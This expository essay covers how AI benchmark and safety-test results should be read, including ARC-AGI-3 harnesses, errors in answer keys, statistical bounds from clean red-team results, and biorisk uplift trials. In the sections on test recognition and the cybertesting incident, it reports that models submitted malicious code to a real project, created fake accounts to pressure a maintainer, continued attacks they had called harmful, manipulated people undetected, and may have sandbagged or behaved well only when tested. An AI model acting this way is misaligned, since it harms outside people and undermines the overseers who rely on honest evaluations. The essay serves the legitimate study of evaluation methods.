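ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles, replaces the coloured grids of earlier versions with small turn-based games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the player gets no instructions and is never told the objective, so it has to explore, work out how the game behaves and decide what to aim for. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, describes plans for more than 1,000 levels in over 150 games. The makers intended the games to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, and to score players on how few actions they need compared with people. A low score can therefore mean that the player solved a game inefficiently or that it didn't solve the game at all.

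At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the ARC Prize organisation's confirmation of the 100% score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

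The set-up here is largely what engineers call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code around a model that builds its prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened. The harness can determine whether a model solves any tasks at all. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that a very small model scored zero on 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, no better than random play, but solved four of them when a phase was added for exploring each game before trying to solve it.

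The March scores were still evidence about the models of the time. Later models do well on the standard set-up, so the games were possible on it, unlike the crossing with six pairs and a three-person boat. Most of the improvement came without the adapted set-up, although developers also had eight months to prepare for games of this type. A better set-up might have helped the March models too, but to find out how much, someone would have to run one of them on a set-up adapted for it. Without that test, the low scores supported the claim that those models could not play the games on the standard set-up, but not the broader claim that language models lack the ability to explore and set goals.

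Which of Astra's two scores matters depends on the claim. The 100% refutes the claim that "no AI system can solve these games", and it is more relevant to customers who would get the same harness. The 70.3% is better evidence of how Astra handles an unfamiliar situation that nobody has prepared it for, which is closer to what the test's makers want to measure.

The details of an adaptation also matter. A harness that only records past moves in a form the model can read removes an obstacle unrelated to the games. If it also tells the model to explore first, or what a goal usually looks like, it does part of what the test was supposed to leave to the model. Harding and Sharadin would allow the first kind of help, and they argue that fair comparisons often need different conditions for different models. By their standard, Astra's 100% does not show that it is better than Fable 5.2 at these games,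 because Fable's 79% did not come from a set-up made for Fable.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Sometimes a low score is a mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Each has an answer, usually a number, that is easy to check and hard to guess. In one, the solver has to find a published calculation for a five-dimensional space-time, adapt it to four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically.

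At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several of the problems wrong. When the team rechecked these with the specialists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. The corrected solutions all matched Astra's answers, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, and that a model never makes the same mistake as the key. If the model is right 60% of the time, the key is wrong in about 22% of the cases where their answers differ. If the model is right 98% of the time, that share rises to about 85%. A tester who trusts the key would give the stronger model a score of about 88% and might conclude that some of the problems were too hard for it.

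Checking only the disagreements would be risky on a multiple-choice test, where a wrong answer can easily match a wrong key. It is safer here because two people or systems working independently are unlikely to reach the same wrong number. The specialists' work was not fully independent of AI, though, because some of them had used AI tools.

Astra failed only one problem, which was also the only one that no agent solved. It gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it, and the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers sometimes have to work from imprecise information. But a problem that no system solves, even systems that solve nearly everything else, may be very hard or badly posed, and the score is the same in both cases. An automated check after the final runs also found two prompts that did not specify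 some conventions, so the team changed the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen.

### Making failures informative

The simplest precaution is to check that each item has a solution. River Crossing with six pairs has 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which makes 8,192 possible arrangements. A program can search them all almost instantly. Physics problems are harder to check, but a second specialist could solve each one without seeing the first solution.

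Easier versions of the same task are a useful control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, so it must have understood the rules and the answer format, and misunderstanding them cannot explain its failure with eight. A benchmark with only very hard items lacks this check, so a score of 1% on it could come from a misread instruction.

Recording which step went wrong also helps. *LEAD* (2026) returns to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, gives the model the best strategy and asks for both the moves and the position after each one. The researchers can then distinguish a bad move from a good move followed by a wrongly recorded position. They also compare long runs with a version in which the model sees only the current position and makes a single move. If the model succeeds at single moves but fails over long runs, it can apply the rule but has trouble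 keeping track of the position.

Comparisons with people need equal conditions. None of the papers in the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute reports how well people would list 255 moves without touching any disks. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models at sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had none of these. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

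A single run can also be misleading. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row and about a 7% chance of failing 25 times in a row. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition, and some of the results look like accidents. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one problem without web access but failed it with access because it kept hitting its output limit. An agent built on the open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without the web and 21 with it. The gap came largely from one early sign error that carried through a set of linked problems, so the lower score alone would have understated the agent's ability.

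Finally, testers need to try more than one way of getting the model to succeed and decide in advance when they will stop. They could choose five prompts, allow the model to run code, set a generous token limit and run each combination 20 times. If the model still solves almost nothing, they can say that it fails under those conditions, which is a weaker claim than saying it cannot do the task, but one that others can check by repeating the test.

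## What a clean safety test shows

Many safety tests count a model's harmful answers, so the best possible score is zero. Testers give the model prompts designed to draw out such answers, and if it gives none, the developer may cite the result as evidence that the model is safe to release. A poor prompt or a small token budget can produce a low score, just as it can in a test of ability. But developers have less reason to look for these faults in a safety test, because they want a low score.

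If a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of some kind of prompt, and each prompt is an independent trial, the probability of no harmful answers in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 299 trials, that is just under 5%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, at least 95% of such tests would produce a harmful answer, so 299 trials without one support the claim that the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. In Mayo's terms, the claim has passed a test with a severity of 0.95. This does not mean the claim is 95% likely to be true, because that also depends on how probable it was before the test.

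After *n* clean trials, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/*n*. A model that gives one harmful answer in a million would pass a 299-prompt test 99.97% of the time, but it would give a hundred harmful answers a day if people sent it a hundred million such prompts a day. Supporting the claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model would pass tests of different sizes. The eight public test sets it reviews each have 250 to 2,100 prompts.

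| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of passing 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

### Do only failures inform?

Some critics conclude from figures like these that clean results are close to worthless and only failures are informative. Kaur disagrees, and tests the idea by comparing two hypotheses about a model, one with a higher rate of harmful answers and one with a lower rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, in favour of the higher rate, is

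[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

On a test of 520 prompts, a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of a clean result, and a model that fails on 0.05% has a 77% chance. The ratio of these two chances is also about 0.77. After a clean result, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 0.5 to 0.44.

If exactly one of the 520 answers is harmful, the ratio is the higher rate divided by the lower rate, multiplied by the same expression with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. In the table, ratios below 1 favour the lower rate and those above 1 favour the higher.

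| Rival rates | Ratio after no harmful answers | Ratio after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Kaur measures strength by the logarithm of the ratio, so that 0.5 and 2 are equally strong in opposite directions. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 1.4 times as strong as a single harmful answer. This comparison is a little misleading because both results favour the lower rate. A model with a rate of 1% would give about five harmful answers in 520 on average, so only one is a good sign. The rates of 0.2% and 0.1% provide a better argument against the slogan. At those rates, one harmful answer counts against the model, but a clean result counts more strongly in its favour.

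For rarer harms the slogan is nearly right. With 520 prompts and two candidate failure rates, one half the other, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result when the higher rate is below about 0.13%. As the rates fall further, the likelihood ratio approaches 1 for a clean result and 2 for a single failure. The slogan is also right about claims that a system "can" or "cannot" produce a harmful answer, because one reproducible example settles them and a clean result barely affects them.

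Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety. Suppose testers can run 100,000 trials to distinguish between two possible rates of harm, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even a clean result cannot halve the odds that it is the true rate. Kaur doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare, but argues that for any that are, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

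How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay should approve a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 trials without a failure if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and a safe one 0.5%, and 92,097 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

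### What counts as a trial

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but test-makers often write many versions of a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. A set of 520 prompts then gives about as much information as 153 independent ones. After a clean result, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

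Reports can also be unclear about what the testers counted. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four of the prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates from this that the rate per prompt is between 0.33% and 3.09%. A user's risk depends on the rate per response, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

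Red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, adapt each prompt to the model's previous answer. A hundred such prompts from one expert therefore count as one trial, though that trial can still be valuable. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Matching that with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5.

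Readers need to know how often the same procedure detects the dangerous ability in a model that has it to interpret a clean result. Developers can measure this rate on a reference model. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

Even a very large test bounds the rate only for prompts like the ones it contains. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Attackers don't write like ordinary users, so this difference doesn't make the attack prompts bad. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a fairer comparison.

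### Claims that an ability is absent

Developers also cite tests with few or no successes as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi), a paper listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning, treats this inference as a hypothesis test. Evaluators set a threshold, such as success in 1% of attempts, and ask whether the results justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below it.

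Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations that found no dangerous capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. This means they had too few trials to be likely to establish those claims, even if the claims were true. If a model fails all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, for example, the upper bound on its success rate at 95% confidence is still about 6%, so 50 attempts cannot show that the rate is below 1%.

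Testing for several abilities requires even more trials for each one. If a model has ten dangerous abilities, each with a success rate of exactly 1%, and evaluators run 299 trials for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten tests will come back clean. The simplest correction Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, the Bonferroni correction, would require 99.5% confidence for each ability, which takes 528 clean trials instead of 299. They also describe checking the evidence as it comes in and stopping once it is decisive, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

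More trials don't help if the test tasks are unlike the dangerous ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that testers cannot observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, but they can check whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on related knowledge. A closer test is to measure how much a model helps people with a difficult task.

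Researchers also differ on what kind of bound a test gives. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as a lower bound, since the system can do at least what it did in the test and may do more in use. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that gives an upper bound on a model's score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. The two views are compatible, but to claim an upper bound, testers must also show that they got at least as much capability out of the model as anyone will later, on tasks no harder than the dangerous ones.

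A large margin makes that argument easier. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, an early language model, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but notes that better software around a model could make it dangerous after release. Failing even easy versions of a dangerous task is therefore better evidence than only just failing the hard version. Sometimes a test is unnecessary. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), GPT-2's architecture and training data are enough to conclude that it cannot process audio.

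### "Could not rule out"

The margin shrinks as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including programs that monitor conversations and block certain dangerous information. Its policy requires these safeguards for models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

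Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold. But the model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on related tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

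For a Bayesian, this decision can be right even if the model is probably below the threshold. If leaving out necessary safeguards is a hundred times as bad as applying unnecessary ones, a developer should apply safeguards whenever the chance that they are needed exceeds about 1%. The decision therefore does not show that Opus 4 was dangerous. A falsificationist would add that Anthropic had not refuted the claim that the model was below the threshold, but had not tested it severely enough to rely on it.

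Anthropic still had to claim that some abilities were absent, because it also determined that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection. A developer that adds protections as a precaution at one threshold doesn't have to claim that its model falls below that threshold, but it still needs good evidence that the model falls below the next one.

### The review of Google DeepMind's argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most capable humans, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

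In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found less evidence than the number of tests suggested. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measured whether the model would notice that its own set-up was blocking a task and change it, so the reviewers estimated that there were only about three distinct tests. If failing one test halves the odds that a model has the ability, 11 independent failures divide the odds by 2,048, but three divide them by only eight.

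The model might also have failed because it was bad at using tools or gave up too early. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they would have missed any awareness that builds up over several sessions. Of the five tests of stealth, the reviewers thought two gave meaningful support to the safety case and two counted weakly against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models steered people towards bad decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

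The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably do what these tests measure. As Kane would have expected, they found only weak support for the broader claim that it lacks the awareness and stealth that would matter in use. They did not publish likelihood ratios because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests were not independent.

The reviewers also rejected the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and this required no stealth. Even perfect tests of stealth would not rule out such harm.

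For systems that could do severe harm, safety engineers typically want the probability of failure to be around one in a billion. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. Reviewers therefore want other evidence, such as formal analysis and checks on how the developer works.

The reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter any bias on the developer's side, and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They held the safety case to the standards for a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or published it only as research. Google DeepMind had itself listed many of the weaknesses, including the possibility that the model had deliberately underperformed.

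### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make a clean result more likely from a dangerous model. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of certain prompts in real use would normally have a 0.5% chance of answering 520 of them without a harmful answer. If it recognises nine out of ten test prompts and behaves well on those, the chance rises to 59%.

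More prompts would eventually catch that model, but not one that recognises every test and behaves well. If a reader thinks one dangerous model in ten would do this, the chance of a clean result from a dangerous model is at least 0.1, however long the test. Clean results can then reduce the odds of danger by at most a factor of ten. Adding different tests doesn't help if the model recognises those too, because, as Kaur points out, all the clean results would come from the same strategy.

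One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which none of the models could reliably tell records of the test from records of real use. AISI called its early results encouraging, but warned that the tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success.

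An accident at AISI later gave researchers a real case to compare with tests. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

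In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this case in October with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 edits. Five of the six other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A safety test made up of questions could have given all of these models a clean result.

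Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs in Anthropic's separate replay, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

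| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
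| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both got a clean result, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. It mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. Whatever a model's reasons for holding back, 100 clean scenarios would still be compatible with unsafe behavior in up to about 3% of cases.

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Neither figure measures awareness precisely, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and asking about the purpose may itself raise suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the newer models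 are better aligned or just better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

A model can also look worse than it is when it suspects it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it believed nobody real was involved, its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in real use.

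Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and in the replays it often gave poor reasons for doing so. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human maintainer might easily have such a file. A model that makes such mistakes could harm real people even if it would never knowingly attack them.

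### Common harms

Safety tests are still informative about frequent harms. If a model attacked outsiders in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the simulations, the chance of ten independent clean runs would be about 1 in 10,000. Seven of the eight test sets in Kaur's review have at least 299 prompts, enough for a clean result to support a rate below 1% if the prompts are independent. With 458 clean trials, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall to a tenth of what they were. Kaur considers that a stronger claim than any developers currently make in their system cards.

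Whether a model recognizes tests also matters less when the harm is common. If a model gives a harmful answer in one real conversation out of a hundred, users and monitors will probably notice soon after release, however well it behaved in testing, and developers can then correct it. For a rare catastrophe, a correction after release may come too late.

Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the rate for one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model, and none of the eight test sets is that large. If a developer claims a new version is safer based on a few hundred prompts, the measured improvement may therefore be due to chance.

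Kaur compares current safety testing with early drug trials, which were too small to detect rare side effects. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators kept using trials but began to demand larger ones with plans registered in advance. AI developers could start by reporting a clean run of 520 independent prompts as an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs for prompts of that kind, instead of saying only that they saw no harmful outputs. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one rate of harm reported with the exact numbers of harmful results and trials.

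## Whether disputes about interpretation can be put to the test

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic agree on how rarely the newer Claude models attacked outsiders in simulations, but disagree about whether those models are better aligned than Mythos 5 or just better at recognising when they are being tested. A dispute like this, over what an agreed score shows, is an interpretive disagreement.

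People may interpret a result differently because they disagree about an auxiliary assumption, such as whether the answer key is right. Someone can usually check the assumption directly, for example by auditing the key. People may also expect different results in new cases. Someone who thinks the newer Claude models are better aligned expects them to behave just as well when nothing around them looks like a test, while someone who thinks they are better at spotting tests expects the attacks to return. If both expect the same behaviour everywhere and differ only about whether to call it "alignment" or "reasoning", no experiment on the model can settle the dispute.

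Most real disputes combine different kinds of questions. The argument over "The Illusion of Thinking" was about whether the puzzles had solutions, how the models would do with a different set-up, and whether slips in a long calculation count as failures of reasoning.

### When only a word is in dispute

The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment have nothing left to find out.

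Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He suggests testing for this by barring the expression and checking whether the parties still have a disagreement that, once settled, would help settle the original question. Two people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer will still disagree without the word "murderer" if one thinks he stabbed somebody and the other doesn't. But two astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet", in which case their dispute is verbal.

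If each side offers a definition, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with two new ones, one for each definition. Suppose one person defines reasoning as reliably solving unfamiliar multi-step problems, and another as applying rules of inference that hold for any subject. They can call these reasoning₁ and reasoning₂. If they agree that a model has reasoning₁ but lacks reasoning₂, and agree on what it will do next, their dispute was verbal.

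The method does not work for every word. If a language's only moral word were "good", barring it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, even though those disagreements might still be real. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with the most basic concepts. "Reasons" probably doesn't express one of them, since people can describe in other words what they expect a reasoner to do. "Ought", as in "developers ought not to release this model", is a better candidate.

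Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal implies that it should stop. Chalmers allows that some verbal disputes are worth having, because laws and contracts depend on what words mean, and because words like "torture" affect how people feel about an act. "Graduate-level reasoning" has some of the same effect in a product launch, since customers may take it to mean the model can do a graduate's job. Two people who agree on everything the model does could still sensibly argue about whether its developer should use the phrase.

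### Five steps

Chalmers's method can be combined with Popper's demand for risky predictions in a procedure for two people who read a score differently:

1. Restate each reading without the contested word. If no disagreement remains, stop, or argue openly about the word.
2. Find a case where the restated readings predict different results, and put numbers on the predictions.
3. Agree beforehand what each outcome would mean, including which outcomes would favour neither side.
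4. Run the test and check the auxiliary assumptions.
5. Record who revised which belief, and by how much.

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of "knights and knaves" puzzles. In these puzzles, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from what they say about one another. An enthusiast says the model reasons, while a sceptic says it matches familiar patterns, because the web is full of such puzzles.

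The enthusiast and the sceptic still disagree when they avoid the contested words, so their dispute is not merely verbal. The enthusiast thinks success depends on the logical relations between the statements, so the model should do about as well on any clearly worded puzzle with the same relations. The sceptic thinks it depends on resemblance to the training data and therefore expects the model to do much worse when that resemblance is gone.

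A tester could separate the two readings by keeping the logic but replacing the islanders with sensors that are always right or always wrong. The sensors would report on one another in an invented notation. People who had never seen either version would solve both, to check that the new one is not harder to read.

The enthusiast predicts that the model's score will fall by at most five percentage points, and the sceptic predicts a fall of at least 20. They agree that a fall of less than 10 points will count for the enthusiast, a fall of more than 15 for the sceptic, and anything in between for neither. With 400 puzzles of each type, fewer than one test in 5,000 would, by chance, show a fall of more than 15 points when the true fall was five, or less than 10 when it was 20. They also fix the prompt and the token limit, so that neither can blame these for the result afterwards.

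If the score falls by four points, the sceptic may concede, or may reply that the model recognised a more abstract pattern, the logical form of the puzzle. But if "familiar pattern" now covers a logical form in any wording, the sceptic and the enthusiast expect the model to succeed on the same puzzles, at least among those of this form. They should then go back to the first step, because they may be arguing only about a word. If the score falls by 25 points, the enthusiast may say that the model does reason, but only about familiar subjects. This narrower claim needs a new test.

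### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

One dispute about language models began in 2022, when Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did well. One example was arithmetic with numbers of a few digits. They called such abilities emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them, so nobody could predict them by extending the trend from small models. The finding worried people who feared that a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

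In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford accepted the scores but blamed the scoring rule. Under an exact-match rule, one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, just as one wrong move invalidates a Tower of Hanoi solution. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets an answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p*ᴸ.

| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on 5-token answers | Accuracy on 10-token answers |
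|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily from one token to the next therefore seems to learn long sums all at once.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by giving arithmetic problems to models of the GPT-3 family. They predicted that partial credit for nearly right answers would turn the jump into a smooth curve, that a larger set of problems would reveal small but real success in the weaker models, and that exact-match accuracy would fall roughly geometrically as answers got longer. All three predictions held. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gave full credit or none.

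The two sides were closer than they seemed, since Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that exact matching might hide gradual progress. Both could say, without using the word "emergent", that exact-match accuracy jumps while partial credit rises smoothly. Which curve matters more depends on the use, since a nearly correct total is of little help to an accountant.

In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training instead of by their size. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until that measure passed a threshold, and smoother scoring rules did not remove the effect. Schaeffer, with other colleagues, found that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small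 models further on a task, which sometimes let them predict whether models with up to four times as much computing could do it. The 2023 experiment refuted the claim that the jumps in arithmetic required a sudden change in the models, but Du's results count against the broader claim that every jump comes from the scoring rule.

### Can AI help a novice in a laboratory?

By early 2025 AI systems were outscoring biologists on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Some people concluded that such a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Others replied that laboratory work depends on manual and visual skills that written tests don't measure.

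Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the tests that eight developers used. They thought a low score on these benchmarks was reassuring but a high score was highly ambiguous. They also thought that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in a real laboratory, but warned that such a trial might not settle the matter. It could overstate the danger by giving participants equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, or understate it by being too short and recruiting participants less determined than an attacker.

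Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran such a trial that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have both internet access and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The main outcome, which the team registered beforehand, was completing all three core tasks.

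For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
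| Result, all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Result, cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Result, cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of the differences between the groups in the table, only the one among regular attenders was statistically significant.

The trial contradicts the median forecast of how many novices would succeed with AI, but not the implied forecast of how much AI would help. If 27% of novices with AI could complete the core tasks, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be less than one in a million. The forecasts also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Too few people finished in either group to rule out that AI doubles novices' chances.

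Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would therefore have found no significant effect about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference. The lack of a significant main result alone therefore favours no difference over a doubling by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5.

Other measures give some support for a small benefit from AI. The group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

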